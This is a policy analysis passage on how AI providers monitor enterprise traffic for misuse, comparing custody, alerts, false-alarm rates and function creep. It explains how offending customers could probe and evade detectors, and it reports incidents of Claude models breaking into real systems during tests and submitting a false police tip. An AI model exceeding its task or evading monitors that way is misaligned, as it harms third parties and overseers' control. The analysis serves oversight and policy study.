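3. Automated systems repeatedly analyse a rolling window of the stored traffic. They look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody has stolen the customer's credentials.
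4. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team collects it from the storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software it already uses to manage security alerts.
5. The team looks up the conversations in its own records and decides what to do.

Wells Fargo, one of the banks that Anthropic consulted, described the arrangement this way: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The customer holds the records but does not run the model or the detector. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, made this less clear when he wrote on X that the monitoring would use automated systems "we provide to you", which might suggest software that the customer runs.

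Anthropic's notes on cost, however, suggest that in at least some deployments the text leaves the customer's environment twice, first to get an answer and later for the detector to read it, while the permanent records stay with the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and reading the data and for "egress", which means moving data out of the account.

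A customer's encryption key cannot hide text from the detector, because software cannot search text that it cannot decrypt. The monitoring system must either be able to use the key or receive the text after something else has decrypted it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticised both companies for not explaining this step, because a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't mean that the company's systems can't. The key helps protect against a thief who copies the storage or a curious employee of the provider, and it lets the customer cut off access.

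Anthropic's batch-processing service rejects new work from EFS customers, and its hosted agent service will not run their sessions. Other functions still work but fall outside the EFS arrangement. If an EFS customer uploads a document through Anthropic's Files API, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it or it expires. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such functions, so a programmer could leave confidential files with Anthropic without noticing.

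Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in November. It was available for Claude bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud, with Microsoft's to follow.

In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For up to four months, some of Anthropic's largest customers could therefore use the models without the cross-request analysis that the company had called essential in August. Anthropic may have judged that established banks and hospitals were unlikely to be attackers. But it had itself cited credentials stolen from such customers as a reason for monitoring, so it accepted a gap in monitoring to keep their business.

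### When Amazon or Google runs the safeguards

Google and Amazon each operate the safeguards for the version of Claude they manage. Amazon's rules divide control over the same conversation between two companies in fine detail.

A Bedrock customer chooses how much retention to allow, from none to storage with human review by AWS. Each model has a minimum, and Bedrock blocks requests from customers who have not allowed that much. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 require the setting that permits human review. Unless a customer has an exemption, AWS keeps all the customer's traffic with these models for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. The setting from June that shared content with the developer still exists but no longer does so. AWS's *Data retention* describes it as a legacy mode and states that Bedrock does not currently share customers' content with model developers.

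Amazon holds the text and carries out the human review. The review exists because of Anthropic's conditions of access. Anthropic cannot read this traffic, but it decides which Claude customers are eligible for zero data retention (ZDR).

For OpenAI's closed models, Amazon keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically. Amazon therefore stores much less confidential text, but it would miss an attack made up of innocent-looking requests. Anthropic's rule covers such attacks but gives customers less privacy.

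AWS may also store a customer's records in a region the customer did not expect. When the nearest data centre is busy, Bedrock can send requests to another region, and AWS then stores the retained text there. A European firm that turns on this function should check which regions it includes.

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on 2 December that Claude could now run inside customers' data centres, on hardware that AWS installs and operates. The customer supplies the space and the electricity. Under EFS, the customer keeps the records and the model stays with the provider. In this arrangement the model is in the customer's building but AWS operates it, so an auditor needs to ask who operates a machine as well as where it is.

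### Does Anthropic see the alert too?

OpenAI has stated what it receives from an alert, but Anthropic has been less clear. In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote that flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". In *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Help Net Security took this to mean that nobody at Anthropic reads the flags, and pointed out that customers would need their own staff to review them.

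Even when an alert goes straight to the customer, Anthropic could also receive a copy, or a message giving only the alert's category. On the platforms where Anthropic runs the detector, its software produces the Safety Case, so that software could easily count cases or record their type. Neither the announcement nor Anthropic's documentation on data retention makes clear whether it does either.

EFS supplements the detectors that check single requests. Anthropic keeps those detectors' results even for ZDR customers, so it probably still learns when an individual request from an EFS customer triggers one. It is unclear whether Anthropic also learns when a dozen harmless-looking requests add up to an attack, which is the kind of attack EFS is meant to find.

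It is also unclear whether Anthropic keeps the text of EFS customers' flagged conversations. Anthropic applies its two-year rule for flagged conversations to ZDR customers and markets EFS as a form of ZDR, so the rule, read literally, covers EFS customers too. That would be hard to reconcile with the promise to keep no copy after the transfer. Anthropic may intend the rule only for the older arrangement, but a customer with privileged documents would be wise to have that confirmed in its contract.

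If Anthropic receives no signal about patterns across requests, the customer alone decides whether to act, even if the customer is the attacker. If it does, EFS is much closer to OpenAI's system than the announcement suggests.

### If the customer deletes the logs

A monitor that works on the customer's storage depends on the customer to keep the records available. The customer could delete records early, withdraw the monitor's permission to use the key, or never set up the storage. It might have an honest reason, such as a patient asking it to erase personal data.

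Anthropic's API checks a customer's account settings and refuses requests to Fable 5 if they do not meet the retention requirement. But this check would not reveal that someone had emptied the storage.

Anthropic has not explained in its announcement or retention documentation what it does about missing records or a withdrawn key, and OpenAI did not address this in its preview. Accounts also differ on how long customers must keep the data. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the 30-day requirement remains and only the storage location changes. The Stack reported that customers would store the data "under their own retention policies". If customers can choose a shorter period, a customer that keeps records for one day has little protection against a week-long attack.

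Both providers can respond because both still serve the model. Without keeping any text, they could count the requests they answer, compare the total with the number of stored records, and suspend a customer whose records fall short. AWS already has a similar power on Bedrock. If it suspects abuse, it may email the customer for an explanation and suspend access if the customer doesn't reply. Deleting the logs doesn't affect the single-request detectors, which work while the request is passing through, but it does prevent the provider from connecting one request with another.

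### The designs side by side

The table shows who has each of the five powers over monitoring under each design. The EFS columns apply when the customer has turned on all three options.

| Power | 30-day retention, bought from Anthropic | EFS, bought from Anthropic | EFS on Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to scan for | Anthropic | Anthropic | Amazon, enforcing its own terms and Anthropic's | OpenAI |
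| Running the detector | Anthropic | Anthropic | Amazon | OpenAI |
| Holding the content | Anthropic | Customer | Customer | Customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Receiving the alert | Anthropic | Customer; unclear whether Anthropic does too | Customer; unclear whether Amazon does too | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Acting on the alert | Anthropic | Customer; Anthropic can still close the account | Customer; Amazon can suspend access | Customer; OpenAI can restrict access |

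The new designs change only the lower three rows. Customers now hold the text and can see the alerts, but they have no say over what the detector looks for. As of late summer, neither company had published the criteria its software uses to classify something as a cyberattack or otherwise unsafe. A bank can therefore check who has opened its logs, but not what in its traders' conversations would trigger an alert.

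Customers may care less about having a say over the list of targets than critics of phone scanning would. Wells Fargo and the other firms that Anthropic quoted praised their control over storage, keys and review, and none publicly asked for a say over the list. But Anthropic chose which statements to publish, so the firms' silence is weak evidence.

EFS is also becoming a condition of other services. Anthropic's verification programme for customers who do cybersecurity work normally requires data retention, and customers who join through Bedrock need EFS. Anthropic thus accepts customer-held records for some of its riskiest legitimate users, which implies considerable confidence in a system that had only just reached public beta.

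### Is it still "zero retention"?

Anthropic announced that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", according to CX Today. Critics replied that a system should not be called "zero data retention" if it stores every conversation and lets the provider's software read it. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, suggested "zero data custody", with Anthropic keeping "a standing read permission".

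The name ZDR can reasonably be defended. ZDR has always been a promise about what the provider keeps, and under EFS the provider keeps no conversations once it has transferred them. ZDR never ruled out the provider's software reading the text, since the model has to read a prompt to answer it and the detectors examined every request even under the old arrangement. Many large companies also log their employees' use of AI for their own purposes, so a stored copy is not new to them. Regulated firms complained mainly about a new outside custodian and outside reviewers, and EFS removes both.

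Under ZDR, the provider's side had nothing left to search once the model had answered. EFS lets the provider's software return to a conversation days later, even with a detector that did not exist when the customer wrote the prompt. A customer that has relied on ZDR to put old conversations beyond anyone's reach would be wrong to assume that EFS does the same.

Stored records can also be stolen or sought in lawsuits. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. Neither company has addressed whether a court in a case against the AI provider could demand logs held on a customer's servers. Opponents in the customer's own lawsuits might also request the logs, and a firm that previously kept none would now have some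 to produce.

Anthropic's technical documentation is more precise than its announcement. It distinguishes "Legacy ZDR" from "EFS ZDR" and explains that under EFS, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. OpenAI applies the ZDR label to Private Safety Processing only when the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, not when it is stored encrypted on OpenAI's own machines.

"Zero retention" is accurate for the provider, but the term is misleading because the customer still keeps the data. A buyer who reads the definition will understand this, but an employee or patient who hears that a company uses AI with "zero data retention" will probably conclude that nobody keeps the conversation. "Complete privacy" is harder to defend because the provider's software reads the stored text and reports on it.

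## False alarms, hidden content and customers who are the offenders

Suppose OpenAI learns that a bank's account has triggered a high-severity cyberattack alert, but only the bank has the conversation. The chance that somebody at the bank is preparing an attack depends on how good the detector is, but even more on how rare such attacks are.

### How many alerts are real

In a hypothetical example, 100 out of 10 million sessions with a model are misuse. A detector catches 90 per cent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent sessions.

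The detector finds 90 of the 100 misuse sessions. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 9,999,900 innocent ones, which makes about 10,000 false alerts. Of roughly 10,090 alerts, 90 are real, or 0.9 per cent. In general:

share of alerts that are real = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of sessions that are misuse, s is the proportion of misuse sessions that the detector catches, and f is the proportion of innocent sessions that it flags.

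| Misuse sessions in 10 million | Innocent sessions wrongly flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | about 10,000 | 47% |

Even if the detector found all 100 cases, the share of real alerts would rise only from 0.9 to 1 per cent. For an alert to be more likely real than false, the detector would have to flag fewer than about one in 111,000 innocent sessions. An alert for common misuse, such as fraud, can therefore deserve more trust than one for rare misuse, such as work on biological weapons, even if the two detectors are equally accurate. OpenAI did not explain whether its severity score measures potential harm or the detector's confidence, so a high score may not mean that an alert is more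 likely to be real.

Sending the alerts to customers divides the real ones among many security teams. If 1,000 customers had 10,000 sessions each, each would receive about ten false alerts, and at most 90 would receive a real one. More than 900 security teams would see only false alarms and would have good reason to stop reading them carefully. A provider that reviewed every alert itself would find about one real alert in every 112.

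After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic ran a search in 2026 to find out whether this had happened more often. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The 9.2 million flags were not exactly false alarms, since a model often has a good reason to be online. But someone who had only the results of the first scan could not have told which flags were the serious incidents, which made up one in every 2.3 million.

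### Published error rates

Neither company included a false-alarm rate in its announcement of monitoring across sessions. A bank would want that number before deciding how many people it needs to read alerts.

OpenAI has published accuracy figures for related software. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort text according to a written policy. For the technical report, OpenAI tested them on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model did so 46.3 per cent of the time and the smaller one 43.6 per cent. OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2 per cent, and GPT-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 43.2 per cent.

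These scores look worse than they are, because a detector that was right 93 per cent of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. The scores also combine missed violations with false alarms, so they can't be used in the formula above. They are more than a year old, and newer detectors are probably better, but it is unclear how much better they are on ordinary business traffic, where almost everything is innocent.

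### What a human reviewer adds

When Anthropic removed its own staff from the process, it acknowledged that human review of flags still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false positives. If reviewers in the example recognised every real case and wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the false alerts, about 100 false alerts would remain alongside the 90 real ones. Making the detector a hundred times less prone to false alarms would have the same effect. At ten minutes an alert, the review would take about 1,700 hours, or most of one person's working year.

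Reviewers need the text and often facts that are not in it. In the four incidents, for example, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A reviewer who believed the instructions would have mistaken a real break-in for an exercise.

The customer's own staff can often learn such facts more easily. They can find out whether the person asking about a software flaw is a consultant hired to test it, and which project a chemist is working on. A reviewer at the provider would have to guess or ask.

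The provider's analysts, however, have seen attacks on many other customers, while a hospital's security team may never have seen one that used AI. The provider also loses a way to improve its detector. Its own reviewers would notice when the software raised a false alarm, but if only the customer reviews alerts, the provider learns of these mistakes only when the customer reports them, which a busy security team has little reason to do. The greatest loss is independent review, though how much that matters depends on who is misusing the AI.

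### When the customer is the victim

When someone steals a customer's credentials, the customer has good reason to act quickly. It can cancel the API key and issue another without anyone reading a conversation first. This takes so little effort that it is worth doing even when the alert is probably false.

The customer has more reason to stop this kind of misuse than to warn anyone else about it. Cancelling the stolen key largely solves the customer's own problem, but the company the thief was planning to attack may still be in danger. Contacting that company means admitting the theft, which could alarm clients and invite a lawsuit.

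### When the misuser is an insider

An employer may deal quietly with an employee who misuses AI, to avoid publicity or to keep a valuable trader. If it dismisses the employee without telling anyone, that person can open an account elsewhere, and the model's developer won't recognise the name because it never received it.

Some employers will act on false alerts. An employee could lose their job on suspicion of developing a weapon because a question about pesticides was misclassified. An organisation can stick to such a decision even after the police have cleared the person, as Google did with a father who had photographed his son for a doctor. An employer that does not know what share of alerts are real cannot judge how much weight to give one in a disciplinary hearing.

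Software companies that build products on another company's model face a commercial version of the same conflict. The Next Web listed Databricks, which sells data and AI tools to other businesses, among the early testers of OpenAI's system. If a client of such a company misuses the model, the alert may go to the software company, which earns money from that client. The company risks its own access to the model if it ignores the alert, but loses a sale if it acts on it. It will probably act sooner against a small client than against its largest one.

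### When the customer is the offender

A company that exists to break into other people's computers will not investigate itself. It can also use the alerts to evade the monitoring, by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller ones until no alert arrives. If only the provider sees the alerts, an offender may not find out that it triggered one until it loses its account.

Later or vaguer alerts would make it harder for an offending customer to test what triggers the detector, but they would also slow down an honest customer trying to stop a thief. Under OpenAI's design, this testing carries some risk for the offender, because OpenAI receives a category and a severity score each time, and a long series of them would look odd. If Anthropic receives nothing comparable from EFS, an offender could practise against the cross-session detector unnoticed.

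One customer that Anthropic quoted praised EFS for giving it "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected." A bank could reasonably want this control, but it is also the control an offender would want most, and the provider may be unable to tell from a customer's alerts whether that customer is an offender.

### Attacks spread over several customers

A careful attacker could steal API keys from three companies and split the work across their accounts. The attacker could use the first account to ask about flaws in a piece of software, the second to write a convincing imitation of its login page, and the third to ask which security products would detect an intruder. Each company would have records of only one part of the plan, and that part would look like ordinary work.

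Both providers have warned about misuse coordinated across accounts. If the accounts all belong to one customer, that customer's records contain the whole attack. If they belong to several customers, only the provider's software could connect the parts, and it would have to compare one customer's text with another's. Neither company said in its announcement whether its software does this.

Many customers might refuse to allow comparisons across accounts. A law firm that accepted automated review of its own records may not have agreed to let the software compare them with a rival's. Alerts would also be awkward to write, because a full explanation to one customer would reveal what had happened in another's account.

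Category signals are a poor substitute. If the 10 million sessions in the example were a month's traffic, there would be about 14 false alerts an hour, so three cyberattack signals from three unrelated companies would not indicate a coordinated attack. A more promising method is to have the detector extract a few specific details, such as the address of the attacker's server or the hash of a malicious file, and to compare only those between customers. Security teams already exchange such details about conventional attacks. This method would catch a careless attacker who used one server throughout, but it would miss the plan above if the three parts had no detail in common.

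### What providers with full access have missed

Providers can also overlook problems in records they can read freely, as Anthropic did twice in 2026, which weakens the case against leaving review to customers alone.

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). The police had not known about the tip, which their website had marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They complained that Anthropic had not informed them for months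 (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists such cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, as one of four kinds of unintended action that had minimal effect on the world. But the police still waited nearly twelve weeks, even though Anthropic had set the task itself and had no customer's confidentiality to respect.

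The second case concerned the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. It had used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have been online, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

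Anthropic does not claim that its safeguards would catch everything. Its *Risk Report* (2026) says that catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if it comes from pervasive misalignment, where a model pursues aims nobody gave it, that the company had not noticed. The report also has a section on important limitations of the company's internal monitoring.

All of this evidence concerns the behaviour of Anthropic's models, mostly inside the company, and does not measure how many criminals the company misses among its customers. But internal use should be easier to monitor, because Anthropic can read everything, knows the people involved and can question them. A provider with access to the text can therefore still miss a problem, so customer-only review should be compared with the monitoring that providers actually achieve.

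The same cases also support keeping records. Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because the transcript still existed. A 30-day log would no longer have contained it, whoever held the log. Anthropic then told the people affected and published its mistakes, whereas a customer that had ordered the misuse would have deleted the evidence.

Anthropic has since added a detector that depends less on anyone searching old transcripts. It watches for a model that tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets online. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The detector might have stopped the break-ins, but probably not the false tip, since that task required Claude to be online.

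### Signals and appeals

A developer that receives only the category of each alert can still count the alerts. If a customer runs 1,000 sessions and the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, there should be about one false alert. If false alerts were independent, the chance of ten or more would be about one in nine million. Apple relied on the same reasoning when it planned to ignore an account until it had 30 matches.

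False alerts about AI use are rarely independent, because some customers' ordinary work keeps triggering them. A company that tests its clients' defences asks about break-ins all day, and a toxicology laboratory asks about poisons. A high count shows that a customer is unusual, which the developer may have known when it signed the contract. The developer would learn more by comparing a customer with others in the same business, or with its own past. If a furniture shop suddenly produced ten cyberattack alerts, for example, the developer would have good reason to call it.

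An appeal lets the customer supply information that the count leaves out. In OpenAI's ordinary process, the company may tell a user the details of a penalty and the reasons for it, and the user can reply with more information (OpenAI). If OpenAI has only a category and a severity score, it can give few details, and the customer has to work out from its own records which conversation led to the penalty.

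Another weakness of voluntary disclosure, which OpenAI's preview did not address, is that the customer chooses what to send. An offender could submit only the innocent half of an exchange, or edit it first. OpenAI could detect edits by keeping a hash of every exchange and checking the submitted text against it, but it would still have to insist on seeing the surrounding exchanges. Refusing to disclose does not prove guilt, because a law firm may have a duty to refuse.

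### Reviewers bound by confidentiality

An outside reviewer could read the conversation and tell the provider only whether it showed misuse. This would help most when the customer is not allowed to show the text to the provider and the provider cannot rely on the customer's own account.

The terms of such a review can vary, as they did in METR's work for Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) published its opinion of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted version. In October, three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, under terms that let the company veto publication or remove any passage. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. They worked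 only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight.

On 15 October Anthropic announced much wider access for METR. Six METR staff would receive company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis. A Japanese news report described the arrangement (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

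METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

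Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objected to this kind of reliance before either of METR's autumn reports appeared. She argued that research on how people might lose control of AI has no settled methods, and that companies do not make standardised claims an auditor could simply confirm or reject. If the evidence stays hidden, other researchers cannot use it to develop better standards.

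Her objection applies less strongly to a single misuse alert. Whether an employee was writing malware without permission is a narrower question than whether a model might one day escape control, and investigators routinely answer similar questions about employees. Hidden evidence is a bigger problem when judging how well a detector works in general, but reviewers could publish the numbers and keep the conversations secret.

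False alarms would be much easier to measure than misses. In the opening example, 1,000 randomly chosen alerts would contain about nine real ones, enough to show that the great majority are false. But the detector missed only ten cases among nearly ten million unflagged sessions. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those sessions would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding even one missed case. To measure misses, somebody would have to plant test attacks and see how many the detector caught.

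METR had access because Anthropic could open its own systems. Anthropic would need a bank's permission to open the bank's records, and the bank might regard the reviewer as one more outsider with access to its clients' secrets. A guilty customer would refuse or choose a friendly reviewer, so the contract would need to name acceptable reviewers in advance and state what happens if the customer rejects them.

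### Suspension without seeing the content

A provider that serves the model can suspend a customer without reading anything. If it suspended the user after every alert in the opening example, and each alert concerned a different user, it would cut off about 111 innocent users for every guilty one. With the detector that wrongly flags 0.001 per cent, it would cut off close to one innocent user for every guilty one, which is still hard to defend if the user is a hospital.

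A false alarm does less harm if the provider responds with something short of full suspension. It can suspend one API key, which is enough to stop someone using a stolen key and causes an honest customer little trouble. It can switch off a single capability, or ask for an explanation and wait a day. It can reserve full suspension for customers that produce repeated serious alerts and refuse both disclosure and an outside reviewer. This rule might occasionally cut off an honest firm with strict duties of secrecy, but without it, a guilty customer could refuse every question and keep using the model.

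Suspension does not protect the people the offender was targeting. A provider that has never read the conversation cannot warn them because it does not know who they are.

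## Function creep: how the list of things scanned for can grow

Customers who hold their own logs still have no say over what the provider's detector looks for. A bank that agrees to a search for cyberattacks this year may find next year that the same software also searches for something else. Critics of phone scanning call this function creep, which means using a monitoring system for more than its original purposes.

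The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined function creep more strictly, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data. Searching for a new strain of malware is not transformative because it continues the same job, whereas searching for employees who talk to journalists is a different job. The change is imperceptible if it comes in such small steps that nobody notices a decision worth debating. Koops argued that people call some expansions "function creep" rather than "innovation" to demand the debate that the gradual change avoided.

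A policy change that a company adopts openly is not function creep, even if it is unpopular. Anthropic announced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026, customers objected, and by September the company had changed its plans. It is less clear whether a change counts as function creep when a company makes it in technical documentation that few customers read.

### Targets, recipients and records

Monitoring can expand to new targets, as when a detector for cyberattacks starts to flag copyright infringement. It can also expand to new recipients, as when alerts meant for a security team start going to the personnel department or the police. Someone may also use stored records for a new purpose, such as evidence in a disciplinary hearing. Each kind of creep needs its own safeguards, since publishing the list of targets doesn't limit who receives alerts, and deleting old records doesn't stop anyone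 from adding targets.

In 2020 Singapore's government told residents that data from TraceTogether, its contact-tracing programme, would serve only to trace Covid contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had already tried to use it in a murder case. This new use required no changes to the software and no extra data. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law limiting police use to seven kinds of serious crime.

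### The argument, tested on past cases

The case for expecting function creep has four steps:

1. The scanner is general, so it will find whatever its operators tell it to look for.
2. Changing the target costs little.
3. The people scanned cannot see the list of targets.
4. Somebody will predictably want to widen it.

If all four hold, the scope of scanning will tend to grow and the people affected will be slow to notice. *Bugs in our Pockets* describes the last step: "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." The paper predicts that courts will order the blocking of intimate pictures posted without consent, and that copyright owners will then seek blocking too. In a blog post introducing the paper, Anderson predicted that the first request would be one nobody could decently refuse, such as a search for missing children, and that the Chinese government would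 then want to know who had photos of the Dalai Lama.

British web blocking is an example of function creep. In 2004 the internet provider BT introduced a filter, Cleanfeed, to block web pages that a charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, had listed as containing child abuse images. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge agreed, partly because BT already had a suitable system and had not argued that the cost would be excessive. In 2014 the same judge ordered internet providers to block sites selling counterfeit luxury goods.

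The filter was general-purpose and cheap to redirect, and within seven years film studios were pressing to extend it for commercial reasons. But the studios made their request in open court, BT opposed it, and the judge published his reasons, so by Koops's definition this was closer to an open change of policy than to creep. The case is good evidence that a company with a working filter has a weaker excuse for refusing to extend it, though it gives little support to the claim that lists grow in secret.

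In December 2008, the Internet Watch Foundation added a Wikipedia page to its blocklist because the page showed the cover of a 1976 rock album, which had a picture of a naked girl. The charity does not publish the list, since it would serve as a directory of abuse images. The public found out largely because the filtering also stopped many British users from editing Wikipedia, and the charity reversed its decision within days. The decision was a disputed judgement within the charity's normal remit, but because the list is secret, it might have taken much longer to come to light if editing had not been affected.

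Other systems have kept to their purpose. The charity's own list still covers only child sexual abuse; the copyright blocks come from the courts. Germany's motorway toll system photographs lorries and records their journeys. Detectives would find these records useful, but German law allows them to be used only for charging tolls and expressly prevents the police from seizing them. As the argument predicts, a politician did push for wider use. Wolfgang Schäuble, who became interior minister in 2005, wanted to open the records to investigations of serious crime, but the ban outlasted his time in office. Changing the use would have been technically easy, but it needed a vote in parliament, so the second step depends on law as well as engineering.

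The scope of the European scanning proposal has both grown and shrunk. *Bugs in our Pockets* reported that the EU's idea of what to target had spread from still images to video and text, and from child abuse to terrorism and organised crime. By November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages.

These cases don't show how often creep happens, because critics collect examples of it, while a database that still serves its original purpose attracts little attention. In an essay for the *New AI Lexicon*, Arif Kornweitz argued that creep is the normal way algorithmic systems work, because people build them to serve many functions. He seems right about the software, but the German toll records suggest that a legal limit can still hold.

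### A detector that takes instructions

With image matching, a government that wanted to find all photos mocking its president would have to collect the photos first. With older machine-learning detectors, it would need examples for training. With a detector built from a language model, it would only have to describe what it wanted to find.

Anthropic's newest detection method is very simple. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to the conversation, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". According to Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because the model has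 already processed the conversation.

On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger detector rated potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Anyone able to edit the instruction could use the method to search for union organising or criticism of a government instead. The new search could start the same day without any examples, though the results might be worse at first because nobody would have tested the wording. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this.

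The breadth of the question also makes it useful. Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The drawback of freezing the list is that a detector confined to it would miss any kind of crime that nobody had thought to include.

Anthropic's Usage Policy partly limits the list of things scanned for, since breaching it is the main example of what Claude should flag. Customers can read that policy, whereas phone owners could not have read Apple's database of fingerprints. However, the policy covers far more than cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a breach is only one example of a "potentially harmful" request.

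Sharing flags with new recipients could also be a bigger problem when each flag includes a sentence explaining it. An alert that reads "cyberattack, high severity" reveals little, but a sentence about a planned takeover or an employee's illness could reveal what the customer wanted to keep private. A company that promises to share only "detector results" should therefore specify whether they include written explanations.

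Customers can test for function creep themselves. A bank, for example, could plant a few harmless conversations about joining a union and see whether it receives an alert. This would catch a careless expansion of what the detector scans for. It would miss a target added secretly on purpose, because whoever added it would presumably send those alerts elsewhere.

### What EFS and Private Safety Processing look for

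The table compares what Anthropic and OpenAI promised when they announced their systems with what was public by late November.

| System and form of creep | At announcement | By late November |
|---|---|---|
| EFS: targets | Serious misuse, including cyber and biological attacks, and stolen credentials | Also agents that exceed their users' intentions |
| EFS: recipients of alerts | Customer | Customer |
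| EFS: other uses of records | No training on business data without permission | No training of models or classifiers |
| Private Safety Processing: targets | Misuse across related interactions; agents that exceed their authority | "Automated safety monitoring", without a list |
| Private Safety Processing: recipients of alerts | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | No change announced |
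| Private Safety Processing: staff access to records | None | None to logs on OpenAI's servers, unless the law requires it |

Anthropic had already given "autonomous misbehavior" as a reason for monitoring in September, so the addition of runaway agents to EFS was less of an expansion than it looks. Pogorelec reported that by November Anthropic was openly describing this as a function of EFS. The word "including" in the September list matters more, because it left Anthropic free to add other kinds of serious misuse without contradicting itself.

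Anthropic has made its commitment on training more specific and now rules out training classifiers on customers' conversations. This would have been an obvious new use for the logs, since real attacks are valuable material for improving a detector. As a result, the detector learns less from the traffic it examines.

OpenAI's terms leave more room for growth. In August OpenAI presented encrypted storage on its own servers as optional, but it can now require specific customers to use it, under the name Private Retention. For one service, the Decisions API, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests as well as the flagged ones. It refers customers to an appendix of a technical white paper for more detail, so the paper it promised for September evidently exists, though OpenAI may have shared it only with customers.

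OpenAI's separate power of Safety Retention applies only when there is a severe risk. Once it applies, however, staff may read anything the classifiers flag as a possible breach of the Usage Policies or the customer's agreement. An investigation into a suspected biological weapon could therefore expose an unrelated case of suspected spam. OpenAI could prevent this by letting staff read only content flagged for the risk that justified the investigation.

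### When the employer reuses the records

EFS stops the provider's employees from reading the stored conversations, but it doesn't stop the customer's employees, and the log contains every exchange, including those that triggered no alert. Suppose an employee asks Claude how to word a complaint about her manager, or whether a medical condition entitles her to lighter duties. If she later sues, and the company has kept the log, it can search her conversations for what she was thinking months earlier. Her lawyers might also demand the manager's conversations with Claude.

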